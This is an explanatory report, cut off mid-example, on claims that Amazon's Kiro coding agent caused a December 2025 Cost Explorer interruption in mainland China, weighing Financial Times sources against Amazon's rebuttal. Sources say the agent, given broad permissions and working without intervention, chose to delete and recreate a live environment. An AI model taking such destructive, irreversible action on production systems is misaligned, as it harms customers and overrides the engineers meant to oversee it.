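# Reports that Amazon's Kiro coding agent caused an AWS outage in December 2025

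## The December 2025 interruption and the systems involved

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud computing business use to track their spending, failed in part of mainland China. On 19–20 February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI coding agent, Kiro, had caused the failure. Its unnamed sources said that engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers used, and that Kiro had deleted and recreated the environment, interrupting the service for 13 hours. Amazon responded in a blog post on 20 February that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

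Both accounts could be true, since an engineer can leave an agent with more access than it needs, and the agent can then use that access to delete something. Much of the argument since February has been over which of these to call the cause. The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving an older Amazon assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon denies that this incident affected its cloud business; a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

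Both incidents are separate from the large AWS outage of October 2025. That outage caused a global disruption and took down apps such as Reddit, Roblox and Snapchat, Reuters noted in its coverage of the Kiro story.

### AWS, Cost Explorer and the Chinese regions

Amazon Web Services (AWS) provides servers, storage, databases and several hundred other services to companies and public bodies, which pay mostly according to how much they use instead of buying their own machines. AWS is a separate business from Amazon's retail store and earns more profit than any other part of the company. GeekWire reported AWS revenue of $35.6 billion and operating income of $12.5 billion for the last quarter of 2025.

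AWS customers pay by use, so a bill can contain many small charges. Cost Explorer shows those charges over time in charts and tables. Without it, a customer cannot easily see what they are spending, but their websites and programs on AWS keep running. Amazon emphasized this in its statements, writing that the interruption did not affect computing, storage, databases or AI services.

AWS groups its data centres into geographic regions and listed 39 of them in February 2026. Customers choose the region where their programs run, and AWS keeps regions largely independent to help keep a fault in one from spreading to others. AWS also groups regions into partitions, which it runs separately, each with its own accounts and sign-in details. The regions in mainland China form their own partition, and an account opened for the regions in Europe or the United States does not work there.

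In its blog post, Amazon said only that the December interruption occurred in "one of our 39 Geographic Regions". An AWS spokesperson said in a statement to reporters that the failure affected one of the two regions in mainland China, but did not say which. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reproduces the statement at length.

An environment is the set of servers, data stores and settings that a piece of software runs on. Engineers usually keep several for the same software. They try out changes in a development environment and check them in a test environment, while the live production environment serves customers. If an engineer deletes a test environment, colleagues may lose some hours of work, but deleting the production environment takes the service down until a person or program rebuilds it.

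### What a coding agent does

AI tools for programmers have changed quickly and differ widely in what they can do. Marc Brooker, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at AWS, divided their history into four stages in a talk on 30 November 2026, according to 智东西's *AWS连甩AI开发新品* (2026). The first was code completion, which proposes the next few words or lines as the programmer types. Next came chat assistants that could write a whole function on request, then agents that work through a task in a loop, and finally several such loops running at once. Seaman's *Introducing Kiro autonomous agent* gives much the same history from inside the Kiro team.

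The defining feature of an agent is that it works in a loop. Suppose an engineer asks one to find out why a service keeps failing and to fix it. The agent reads the request and any files and error logs it can open, then drafts a plan. Next it runs a command, such as one that lists the servers and their condition. The output goes back to the language model at the agent's core, which uses it to produce the next command, and the agent runs that too. This continues until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the agent stops to ask the engineer a question.

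A language model by itself only produces text. In a completion tool or a chat assistant, nothing happens until a person copies, saves or runs that text. In an agent, the surrounding software treats some of the text as instructions and carries them out. If the agent has access to a live system, a bad command takes effect as soon as it runs.

A person can still stop a command before it runs if the agent pauses for approval. The AWS spokesperson told TechRadar that Kiro does this by default and that users configure which actions it may take. Human review therefore depends partly on those settings and partly on how closely the user reads each request before approving it. The Financial Times quoted a senior AWS employee who said that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention.

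AWS's own figures make the temptation to step back easy to understand. 智东西 reported from the same event that developers in Amazon's retail business who added AI tools but kept their old habits became roughly 10 to 30 percent more productive. Teams that rebuilt their way of working, in part by having agents check their own results, released code four times as often at the median. These figures come from a vendor that was launching new products at the conference, and frequent releases are not necessarily good ones. But they do show that Amazon has been encouraging its engineers toward the second approach.

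### Kiro

AWS released Kiro as a preview on 14 July 2025, a date that SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro* (2025) fixes. In its first form it was an integrated development environment, or IDE: the program in which a software engineer writes, runs and corrects code. (This "environment" is a workbench on the engineer's computer and has nothing to do with the live environment that the agent allegedly deleted.)

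Kiro's selling point was the written specification. In *Introducing Kiro*, Swaminathan and Singh present the product as a solution to a common problem with AI-written software, which is that a few prompts can produce a working program without anyone recording its assumptions. In their example, a developer working on an online craft shop types a one-line request for product reviews. Kiro first expands the request into requirements, with conditions that the finished feature must meet, including edge cases that developers usually handle as they build. It then drafts a technical design based on the existing code and the approved requirements, and breaks the design into an ordered list of tasks, each linked to a requirement. The developer can start the tasks one by one and afterwards inspect a record of what the agent changed. The developer can also set up "hooks", small automations that start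 an agent when something happens, such as someone saving a file.

That procedure suits building a new feature. The launch post does not discuss repairing a running service, which is a different job and often done in a hurry. Amazon's public statements do not establish whether the engineers in December worked from a specification.

Kiro left preview on 17 November 2025, about a month before the interruption, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro into general availability with team features and CLI support* (2025). The CLI, or command-line interface, is a version of Kiro for the terminal, the text window in which engineers type commands to a computer. Swaminathan and Ilinca write in *Kiro is generally available* that this version can read and write files, run commands, and call APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends instructions to another. Engineers create and delete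 AWS servers through such interfaces, so an agent that can call them can do the same if it has the necessary permissions. Customers could also define their own agents with tool permissions approved in advance.

The November release also added checkpoints. Kiro saves one each time the agent makes a change or takes an action, and the user can return to an earlier one. Swaminathan and Ilinca recommend the feature to people who are far along in a coding task and do not want to lose their progress. It is not evidence that a user could have restored a deleted production environment the same way, because rolling back a project's files does not bring back a deleted server.

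By the end of 2025 AWS had also announced a more independent version, the Kiro autonomous agent, which Seaman describes as belonging to a class of agents that "work independently" and keep track of context as they go. "Kiro" could therefore mean an editor, a terminal program or an agent that works largely on its own. Amazon's February blog post does not specify which of these, if any, the engineers were using. The current product is not a reliable guide to the December 2025 version either, because by October 2026 Kiro's *Move beyond AI coding to agentic engineering* was advertising agents that work in parallel and learn from each session.

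Kiro is an internal Amazon tool, as some accounts of the story say, but it is also a product sold to outside customers. Amazon used it internally from the start, and Re Ferre's *This is fine... (really)* mentions a good deal of testing inside the company before the launch. More than 100,000 outside developers tried the preview in its first week, which led AWS to start a waiting list, and the November release added team subscriptions for companies. Amazon therefore had both a product and a service to protect when it answered the Financial Times. GeekWire likewise observed that a company that sells such agents to its cloud customers has particular reason to dislike stories about agents causing outages.

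In late November 2025, Reuters reported in *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) on an Amazon memo that made Kiro the company's recommended AI development tool and ruled out support for additional third-party tools. Two senior vice-presidents, one of them from AWS, had signed it, and Amazon confirmed that it was genuine. The memo appeared only weeks before the interruption. It shows that Amazon was steering its engineers towards Kiro, but it does not prove that the Cost Explorer engineers chose Kiro for that reason, or that they would have worked more cautiously with another tool.

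The policy lasted about half a year before Amazon opened two rival coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to its staff, according to Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*. A spokesperson said at the time that 83 percent of Amazon's engineers were using Kiro.

The phrase "Amazon's AI" is slightly imprecise because Kiro relies in large part on technology from Anthropic, according to Reuters. The first terminal version ran on Anthropic's Claude models. Amazon built the surrounding software that runs commands, requests approval and keeps checkpoints.

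### Amazon Q Developer

Amazon Q Developer, the assistant in the disputed second incident, is older than Kiro. AWS previewed it in 2023, and AWS's *Amazon Q Developer is now generally available* (2024) dates the full release to 30 April 2024. It answered questions about AWS, completed code as the programmer typed, and helped diagnose errors. It could also fetch and analyse a customer's data from Cost Explorer, though this has no known bearing on the dispute.

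Amazon Q Developer and Kiro can both act as coding agents. Real Python's *Amazon Q Developer* explains that the 2024 release of Q Developer already included a software development agent that could plan a change and carry it out across several files. AWS later renamed the Amazon Q command-line program Kiro CLI, so part of the older product became part of the newer one. A report that an incident "involved Amazon Q Developer" therefore leaves open whether the software acted on a system itself or wrote code that a person then used.

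AWS is retiring most of Amazon Q Developer in favour of Kiro. It closed new sign-ups on 15 May 2026 and will end support for the editor plugins and paid subscriptions on 30 April 2027. The assistant in the AWS web console will remain, according to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement*.

### Roles, peer review and the Correction of Error

Amazon attributes the December interruption to a "misconfigured role". In AWS, a role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. One role might allow only reading spending records, while another might allow deleting servers. AWS refuses any request that the sender's permissions do not cover.

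If an engineer gives a role too few permissions, work fails and people notice the mistake at once. Excess permissions cause no such failure, so they can go unnoticed for years, until a person or program uses them. An agent commonly acts with the permissions of the engineer who starts it, including any excess ones.

After the December interruption, Amazon introduced what it calls "mandatory peer review for production access". In software teams, peer review usually means that a colleague reads and approves an engineer's code change before release. On a plain reading, Amazon's phrase means that a colleague must approve a person's access to the live system. It does not necessarily mean that the colleague approves each command that the person, or the person's agent, then runs.

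After an operational failure, Amazon's teams write an internal review called a Correction of Error (COE), which typically sets out what happened, why, and what the team will change. Amazon says it has worked this way for more than two decades and reviews incidents whether or not they affected customers. A COE would be the obvious document for settling the Kiro dispute, but Amazon does not normally publish them. The Decoder, summarising the Financial Times, mentions an internal postmortem on the failure of AWS's cost management features, and TechRadar adds that Amazon never released it publicly.

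## Who said what, when, and on what evidence

The public dispute began on 19 February 2026, about two months after the interruption, and both sides had stated their positions within a day or so. Neither side offered a document or a named witness. The Financial Times relied on people it did not identify, and Amazon answered through unnamed spokespeople and a blog post credited only to its staff. The accounts can still be compared by how each person might have known what they said and how precisely they said it.

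### The order of events

Press reports date the interruption to "mid-December", and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives an estimated date of 15 December. Amazon posted its postmortem internally at some later point.

On 18 February 2026, AWS released new features for Kiro, including one meant to help engineers fix a specific bug without changing too much else. The Financial Times published its article, by Rafe Rosner-Uddin, late the next day, and the story overshadowed the release, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. Ars Technica republished the article.

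Amazon had spoken to the newspaper before publication, so the article included its response. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* dates Amazon's first reply to another outlet, Reuters, to the same Thursday. AWS sent much the same statement to several technology publications, some of which had already run the story and added the statement as an update.

Amazon published a blog post titled "Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI" on the afternoon of Friday 20 February. By then the story had spent seven hours at the top of Techmeme, a site that ranks technology news. After GeekWire reported on the post, an AWS spokesperson contacted the site to add that the second incident took place outside AWS.

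### The sources behind the February article

Rosner-Uddin's central claim came from four "people familiar with the matter", and other claims had different sources. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the four people supplied both the account of what Kiro did and the 13-hour figure.

In journalism, "people familiar with the matter" could mean the engineer who gave Kiro the task, a colleague who helped restore the service, a manager who attended the review, or someone who heard about it secondhand. The Stack described the four people as Amazon employees, which may well be right, but the phrase could also refer to a contractor or a former employee.

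Four sources is a respectable number for a news story. They are not necessarily four independent witnesses, though. If all of them had learned what happened by reading the same postmortem, their agreement would show only that the postmortem gave that account. (That would still be worth knowing, since Amazon's own engineers would have written it.)

Rosner-Uddin reported that the postmortem existed but did not claim to have read it. TechRadar also attributes the newspaper's information to the four people, not to the document.

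The origin of the story's most quoted words, "delete and recreate the environment", is unclear. They appeared in quotation marks, and TechTarget attributes them to an anonymous source, but that source might have been repeating a line from the postmortem or text that Kiro produced when it proposed its plan. Kiro's own output would be good evidence of what the agent set out to do, while a colleague's summary from memory two months later would be weaker, especially on a detail such as what the agent "decided".

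For the second incident, Rosner-Uddin cited "multiple" Amazon employees, who said that AI tools had now been at the centre of a service disruption twice in recent months. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports that three employees said the earlier case involved Amazon Q Developer. These three may be among the "multiple" employees rather than additional sources. As reported, this claim is much less detailed than the one about Kiro. Nobody said which service failed, for how long, or what the assistant had done.

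The best-known judgment in the article comes from one senior AWS employee, who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The same employee said that engineers had let the agent work without intervention and that there had been "at least two production outages". A senior employee could plausibly have seen the internal reviews of both incidents, but could also be several teams away from Cost Explorer. "Foreseeable" is an opinion, and readers do not know whether this person had warned anyone beforehand. Someone trying to make the story as damaging as possible would probably have left out "small", which matches what Amazon says about the scale.

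Employees also told the Financial Times that AI tools received the same permissions as the people operating them, and that in both cases the engineers had not needed a second person's approval. Techzine does not report how many sources said this.

### The 80 percent target

The article described the incidents in the context of a company-wide push to use AI. According to Sherwood News' *Amazon's AI bots have been behind multiple AWS outages*, employees said Amazon had set a target for 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely tracking how many did. Some also told the newspaper they doubted the tools were useful for most of their work because of the risk of errors.

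The same day, The Information reported that Amazon was using an internal system called Clarity to track how often employees used AI tools. Managers could see which tools each employee used and how often they used Kiro, and the company considered this in personnel evaluations, according to Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'*. Amazon has since said that it does not require teams to use AI tools. That statement is compatible with having a usage target, but employees whose managers can see their usage may feel little difference between a target and a requirement.

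None of this is evidence about what happened in December. An engineer can meet a once-a-week target by asking an assistant to explain an error message or write a test, without giving an agent access to a live system. The target helps explain why someone at Amazon might use Kiro when a service needed fixing, but it doesn't show that the Cost Explorer engineers used it for that reason, and the four sources, as reported, did not say they did.

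### Amazon's successive statements

Amazon's first recorded response is in the Financial Times article itself, where it said that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved" and that the cause was "user error, not AI error". It said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon also said that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The press accounts mention no figures, so it is unclear whether anyone had compared the error rates.

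By calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", Amazon accepted that they were involved. In this first account, then, Amazon and the four sources agreed that an AI tool had played some part but disagreed about whether that part mattered.

In a more specific statement emailed to Reuters and others, AWS now gave the cause as "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The statement no longer included the word "coincidence", although CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* still reported coincidence as the company's position. The spokesperson also objected to the scale that the headlines implied, telling Reuters that the event had interrupted a single service, "not AWS generally", according to the agency's fuller report of 20 February by Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh.

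An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack, "In this case, an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected." This is more informative than most of the company's statements because it describes one person and a mechanism instead of a general category. It came directly after two assurances about how Kiro keeps developers in control, which would be odd to mention if the engineer had not been using Kiro.

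The statements are less consistent about how many events there were. The version that went to Techzine, TechRadar and The Decoder begins with "this brief event" but later says that AWS added safeguards "following these events". The version that Sherwood News added at 5:50 p.m. Eastern time on 20 February opens with "These brief events were the result of user error" and then mentions "the December service interruption". This second version most naturally reads as acknowledging two events and giving the same cause for both, though the plural in the first could, on its own, be careless drafting. Techzine also reports that Amazon told the Financial Times both cases were user errors. Amazon's later denial concerns whether the second event affected AWS, so the plural does not contradict it.

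Sherwood News also received a longer list of safeguards, which included peer review, "enhanced training on AI-assisted troubleshooting" and "resource protection measures". The article had also mentioned staff training, but the accounts of it don't include what the training covered. Amazon's blog post named only peer review.

The omitted item is awkward for Amazon because training people in AI-assisted troubleshooting is a strange remedy if the AI tool was involved only by coincidence. Amazon could reply that it was being thorough, and that a company with many thousands of engineers using such tools should train them anyway. Still, the reference to AI-assisted troubleshooting fits rather well with the senior employee's description, in which engineers had a problem to fix and gave it to an agent. It is also the closest Amazon has come in these statements to describing what the engineers were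 doing at the time.

Amazon's claim about customer inquiries became firmer. AWS told Sherwood News that it was "not aware of" any related inquiries, while Amazon wrote in the blog post that it "did not receive any". The second version is a definite claim about the company's records, which only Amazon can search.

### What Amazon disputed in the February rebuttal

GeekWire pointed out that the newspaper's original story already included Amazon's core defence, user error and not AI error, and that Amazon's blog post largely repeated it, more prominently and pointedly. In the post, Amazon promised to correct "inaccuracies" and disputed two points, the cause of the interruption and the claim that a second event had affected AWS. The table compares the article's main points with the post.

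| Point in the February article | Who it came from | Amazon's February rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro's changes led to the interruption | Four people | Contradicted: user error, "not AI" |
| A second incident affected AWS | Multiple employees, three of them on Amazon Q Developer | Contradicted: "entirely false" |
| The engineer's permissions were too broad | Amazon | Restated as "a misconfigured role" |
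| Any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same issue | Amazon | Restated almost word for word |
| AWS added peer review afterwards | Amazon | Restated |
| The interruption lasted 13 hours | Four people | No duration given; "brief" |
| Kiro deleted and recreated the environment | Four people | Not mentioned |
| The engineers did not need a second person's approval | Employees | No direct answer; peer review is now mandatory |
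| Amazon wants 80 percent of developers using AI weekly | Employees | Not mentioned |

The first contradiction is narrower than it looks, because Amazon rejected a conclusion about blame but did not address the sequence of events the four sources described. TechTarget noted at the time that the company had neither confirmed nor denied that a Kiro agent deleted a production environment. The word "Kiro" appears in the title of Amazon's post but not in its text.

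Amazon's post did not deny that Kiro had deleted something, which makes the sources' account somewhat more likely. If Kiro had deleted nothing, saying so would have been the strongest correction available and would have helped Amazon sell Kiro to other businesses. Amazon was willing to contradict the newspaper, and called another of the newspaper's claims "entirely false" in the same post. However, companies seldom repeat an embarrassing phrase in order to deny it, and a press office may prefer a short post with one message. The omission is not an admission, and it tells us little about details such as how much the agent deleted.

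It is less significant that Amazon left out the 80 percent target. Amazon had no need to discuss a staff target in a post about an outage, and the number does not obviously reflect badly on the company.

Amazon also left mainland China out of the post, although it had been telling reporters the location. The phrase "one of 39 regions" is accurate, but it makes the event sound small.

Reporters remarked on the tone of Amazon's response as much as its content. Mike Isaac of the New York Times wrote on X that it was "the most prickly" response he had seen from Amazon in years. He compared it to the period when Jay Carney, a former White House press secretary, led Amazon's public policy and defended the company forcefully. The Stack counted 252 words and complained that they did not explain who counts as a "peer", or whether the new review applies when an agent gets access to production. Engadget's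 *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, which added the full text on 21 February, took Amazon to be objecting to the word "outage" as well. That reading seems fair, because Amazon's statements refer to an "interruption", a "disruption" or an "event".

An irritated reply from a company is poor evidence of whether a newspaper's report was accurate, because the company might write one in response to either an error or an accurate report that came at a bad time for sales.

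### Unnamed insiders and a company with the records

The case for believing the insiders is that several gave a specific account, and the parts Amazon has addressed were mostly accurate. There was an interruption in December, customers used the affected system, AI tools were involved, and AWS tightened its controls afterwards. People who were right about those things had some access to what happened. Unlike its readers, the Financial Times presumably knows who they are and had a chance to judge how they knew.

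Their motives are harder to assess. Someone who disliked the November memo favouring Kiro, which Reuters had reported, or who thought the company was adopting agents too quickly, had a reason to talk to a reporter and to put the agent at the centre of the story. Such a person might well emphasise the agent's decision over the missing approval step. That would not make the account false, and unhappy employees are often the only people willing to disclose a failure.

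Insiders can also be honestly mistaken about events outside their own team. At a company as large as Amazon, an AWS employee might hear about an incident involving an internal tool and assume it was an AWS incident. If the spokesperson's remark to GeekWire is correct, something like this may have happened with the second event.

Amazon is in a far better position to know, because it has the permissions attached to the role, the engineer who used it and the internal postmortem. Its descriptions of the event as "brief" and "extremely limited" deserve little weight, since any company would say the same. Its specific claims deserve more. Amazon says the event affected one service in one region, prompted no customer inquiries and had no effect on storage or computing. Many employees and customers could contradict those claims if they were untrue, and being caught in a plain falsehood would hurt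 a listed company more than the original story. Amazon's admission that one of its own engineers had more access than anyone expected is also credible, because it is embarrassing for a cloud provider whose customers rely on it for this kind of access control.

Amazon also has a clear interest in the outcome, which matters most when judging its account of the cause. "User error" protects Kiro, which Amazon sells, and blames an employee who has not spoken publicly. Amazon could have supported this explanation by publishing part of its postmortem, even a short summary of which commands ran and who approved them, but it gave only a brief phrase. Amazon's statement is the best evidence of what the role permitted, but the only account of what Kiro did with those permissions comes from the four unnamed people.

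## How large the interruption was

The two accounts differ most clearly on how long Cost Explorer was down. The four people who spoke to the Financial Times said 13 hours, while Amazon called the interruption "brief" in its blog post and in statements to Reuters, TechRadar and CRN. Amazon did not give a duration or deny the 13-hour figure in any of them.

Amazon argued in its blog post that the event was small, so it had good reason to publish a shorter figure for the Cost Explorer interruption if it had one. The 13-hour figure is therefore probably about right, although it still comes only from the four unnamed people.

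"Brief" has no fixed meaning for an online service, but engineers often measure reliability as the share of a month in which a service works. A common target is 99.9 percent, which allows about 45 minutes of failure in December. A 13-hour interruption would lower December's figure to about 98.3 percent. The interruption was long by that standard, though a long failure matters less in a tool people use occasionally than in a payment system.

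Both descriptions might still be accurate, because the length of an outage depends on what counts as its start and end. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that in the October 2025 outage, the database service where the trouble began had errors for just under three hours, but the whole event lasted more than fourteen. Cost Explorer could likewise have been unreachable for a short time and then slow or incomplete for the rest of the 13 hours, though Amazon has not offered that explanation.

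Nobody has said when the interruption began. It could have covered a whole working day in China, or fallen entirely within the fifteen hours between working days, from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m.

### What stopped and what kept running

Accounts largely agree on the outage's maximum extent. Amazon says that the failure affected one service in one region in mainland China, and that computing, storage, databases and AI services kept working. The newspaper's sources, as other outlets reported them, did not claim wider damage, and even the senior AWS employee who criticised the company called the outages "small". Engadget wrote that the outage "primarily impacted China", which could imply effects elsewhere, but it described none.

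During those hours, customers in China would have lost Cost Explorer's view of their spending. According to AWS's *Billing and Payment*, a guide for customers in China, the tool shows up to 12 months of past costs and forecasts the next three. AWS's *Amazon Cost Management is now available in Amazon Web Services China* (2020) explains that customers can also filter and group their charges, and that the tool recommends ways to save money. It might suggest a smaller server when the current one is larger than needed, or a discount for committing to a server in advance.

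A company's software can also request spending figures from Cost Explorer through an API, for use in a daily report or an internal system that charges each department for its share. AWS's *Using the Amazon Cost Explorer API* describes queries as broad as a month's total cost and as narrow as the number of daily writes to a production database. During the interruption, these requests would presumably have failed, leaving gaps in any report that relied on them.

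Customers' servers kept running, and AWS offers other ways to follow costs. It emails customers in China a monthly invoice and shows the bill on a separate page. It also offers two related tools, which it documents separately. Budgets sends an alert when spending passes a limit the customer has set, or looks likely to. The Cost and Usage Report is a detailed file of charges that AWS delivers to the customer's own storage. These tools may share internal systems with Cost Explorer, but if Amazon is right that only one service failed, both kept working.

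Customers were probably most exposed if they had set up no alerts and were looking for the cause of a sudden rise in costs. They could have lost most of a day while the charges continued.

Amazon's claim that it received no customer inquiries is plausible for a failure of this kind, but customers may still have noticed, since someone who cannot load a spending chart may just try again the next day. Local companies operate the AWS regions in China. AWS's *Amazon Services by Region* names Beijing Sinnet Technology as the provider in Beijing and Ningxia Western Cloud Data Technology as the provider in Ningxia. A customer might have complained to one of those companies instead of to Amazon, and Amazon did not make clear whether the "we" in "we did not receive any customer inquiries" included them.

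Customers complain about Cost Explorer when they have a strong enough reason. Dina (2026) reports in *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* that a separate fault in July 2026, an error in unit prices, led AWS to email users estimated charges of up to $2.5 trillion. One user with 19 cents in charges received an estimate of $2.5 billion. An email like that is much harder to overlook than a chart that fails to load, so the absence of a similar outcry in December is weak evidence of how many people the interruption affected.

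### One region or a whole partition

Corey Quinn advises companies on their AWS bills and writes a newsletter about the business. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) objected that Amazon had played down the event as "one of 39 regions" when Cost Explorer had failed "for an entire partition".

The partition in mainland China consists of two regions, Beijing and Ningxia. If they share a single Cost Explorer, a failure makes the tool unavailable to all customers in the partition, whereas if each region had its own, a failure in one would not affect customers in the other.

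AWS's documentation indicates that its two China regions, Beijing and Ningxia, share one Cost Explorer service. When AWS brought Cost Explorer to China in July 2020, it offered the tool to customers of both regions but placed the service endpoints, the network addresses that receive requests, in Ningxia. AWS's table of services by region, updated on 28 February 2026, has a tick for Cost Explorer under Ningxia but not under Beijing. AWS's *Ningxia Region Endpoints* lists two addresses for Cost Explorer, both with Ningxia's region code, and its *Beijing Region Endpoints* lists none. The arrangement was very probably the same during the December 2025 interruption, since the 2020 notice predates it and the 2026 table was updated after it.

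Quinn's objection therefore holds if the whole service in Ningxia failed. A company whose servers were all in Beijing depended on Ningxia for its spending charts, and AWS listed no alternative address in Beijing. But Amazon said only that the service "was affected", and nobody has published the share of requests that failed. An address also shows only where requests arrive, and some of the servers behind it may be elsewhere.

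Amazon's phrase is accurate about where the fault occurred but misleading about which customers it affected. The version AWS gave TechRadar, "one of our two Regions in Mainland China", is more misleading, because a reader would assume that customers in the other region were unaffected. Quinn could see no clear reason for Amazon's wording. It may have been deliberate, or a press officer may not have known that the two regions share the tool.

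Even with the phrase corrected, the event was not large. On Quinn's reading, customers of two of AWS's 39 regions lost one billing tool, Cost Explorer, for about half a day. A multinational with accounts inside and outside China could still have looked up its spending outside China, since the partitions are separate. Amazon has not said how many customers use Cost Explorer in China.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

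AWS had a far larger failure two months earlier. The two events are unrelated. They occurred in different partitions and began in different services, and AWS gave them different causes. They are easy to confuse because their reported lengths are similar.

The October outage lasted about fourteen and a half hours, from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 to 2:20 p.m. the next day. It affected most services in Northern Virginia, AWS's most popular region, according to InfoQ (2025). Engadget lists Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo among the disrupted services.

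AWS traced the outage to a fault in its automation for DNS, the system that translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. The fault affected the records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so AWS uses software to keep them current. One program plans which machines should receive traffic, and three independent copies of a second program apply those plans.

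On 19 October one of the three copies was running unusually late. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but that check was out of date by the time it applied the plan, so it overwrote a newer plan with an old one. Another copy was clearing away old plans at that moment and deleted this one, which was many versions behind. The deletion removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the records in a state that the software could not repair, so engineers had to fix them by hand.

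The failure then spread. Servers already running stayed healthy, but for hours customers had trouble starting new ones. People who phoned companies that run their call centres on AWS heard busy tones, error messages or silence. Some effects reached beyond Virginia. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, in every region could not run queries with one common type of sign-in. For nearly three hours customers could not open or view support cases, so many could not have sent AWS an inquiry through the normal channel.

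Nobody has described a disruption in December comparable to the October outage. Both Amazon and the newspaper's sources described the failure of one system, and Reuters, GeekWire, TechRadar, CRN and Engadget named no company whose own service went down because of it. AWS did not attribute any of the October outage to an AI tool.

### Public records of the interruption

AWS published a Post-Event Summary of the October outage. It promises these reports when an issue has "broad and significant customer impact" and also meets a technical condition, such as the failure of a significant percentage of a service's infrastructure. AWS lists 18 of them, going back to April 2011. The most recent covers the October outage, and there is none for December 2025.

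AWS published no summary of this interruption, which is what one would expect if it was as small as Amazon says. But this is weak confirmation, because AWS publishes so few of these summaries and none of the 18 is for a region in China. A considerably larger failure there might also have gone without one.

The same five outlets quote no affected customers and cite no status notice from the time. Their information about the interruption comes from what the Financial Times or Amazon said two months later.

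AWS posts current and recent problems on its Health Dashboard, and a notice there could show when the interruption started and ended. The main dashboard keeps 12 months of history. The regions in China have a separate dashboard, and if it has the same limit, any entry for the interruption will disappear in mid-December 2026.

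## What "delete and recreate the environment" would mean

Engineers often delete and recreate environments, but mostly ones that no customer uses. Four sources told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to do this to a live system and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Whether those two claims are consistent depends partly on how engineers build an environment and how long it takes to rebuild one.

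### Infrastructure as code

An engineer can set up a server by clicking through AWS's web pages, but that leaves no convenient record of the settings. For larger systems, engineers usually describe what they want in a text file and have a program create it, a practice called infrastructure as code. AWS's own program for this is CloudFormation. HashiCorp's Terraform does the same on AWS and other companies' clouds.

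The text file, or template, lists resources such as servers and databases, with the settings for each. AWS's *How CloudFormation works* explains that CloudFormation reads the template and sends matching requests to other AWS services. If the template lists a small server, CloudFormation sends the server service a request to create one of that size. It then manages the template's resources as a single unit, called a stack.

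To change a running system, the engineer edits the template and submits it again. CloudFormation compares the new version with the old one and changes whatever differs, so deleting a few lines of text can delete a real database. Terraform has a setting that prevents a resource from being destroyed, but HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* warns that it doesn't help if someone removes the resource's whole entry, because that removes the setting too.

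One template can produce both a test copy and a production copy of the same system. In an introduction to these tools, AWS writes that a single template can create "an entire environment", and labels its diagram of an environment "environment (stack)". In that sense, deleting and recreating the environment means deleting the stack and rebuilding it from its template. But engineers also use "environment" more loosely, and the person who supplied the phrase may have too.

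### Updates, replacements and teardowns

AWS's *Understand update behaviors of stack resources* sorts changes by their effect on a running resource:

- An update with no interruption leaves the resource working throughout. Some settings on CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, change this way.
- An update with some interruption keeps the resource but may disturb it for a while, as when CloudFormation reconfigures a server.
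- A replacement creates a new resource and deletes the old one.

The effect depends on which setting the engineer changes, and it can be hard to guess. Renaming a database replaces the whole database, and so does changing its port, the number that other programs use to connect to it. AWS warns that the old data is lost unless someone has backed it up. An engineer can first generate a preview, called a change set, that shows which resources the update would replace.

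When CloudFormation replaces a resource, it usually creates the new one first, redirects everything that depends on the old one, and then deletes the old one, so customers may notice very little. Terraform by default destroys the old resource first, because many kinds of resource need a unique name and the old and new versions cannot exist at the same time. The service is then down for at least as long as the rebuild takes.

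The one-line teardown command in AWS's *Deleting a stack* deletes every resource in the named stack unless someone has turned on a setting called termination protection. An engineer would type the same command for a test stack and a production stack, changing only the name.

CloudFormation normally deletes a resource's contents along with the resource. For some databases, it first saves a snapshot, a stored copy of the data, according to AWS's *DeletionPolicy attribute*. Engineers can also set a resource to survive a teardown, but keeping the old resource when CloudFormation replaces it requires a second setting, described in AWS's *UpdateReplacePolicy attribute*. An engineer who knew only about the first setting could still lose a database by changing its port.

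Deleting and recreating a test environment does little harm, because the data is usually disposable, and it clears away the remains of earlier experiments. It is also quick. In Classmethod's *Trying Out CloudFormation's New Feature, Express Mode*, a small stack took 182 seconds to create normally and 61 seconds in a faster mode, which AWS offers to developers who repeatedly create and delete stacks. In production, the same procedure removes the servers that customers are using and possibly their data.

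### A hypothetical teardown

This example uses an invented service, far simpler than Cost Explorer must be. A company runs a website that shows customers charts of their spending. Its template lists a database holding two years of charges, four servers that draw the charts, and a role that lets the servers read the database. (The role that Amazon called misconfigured was a different kind, one that an engineer was using.) The servers are malfunctioning, so someone deletes the stack, intending to recreate it straight away.

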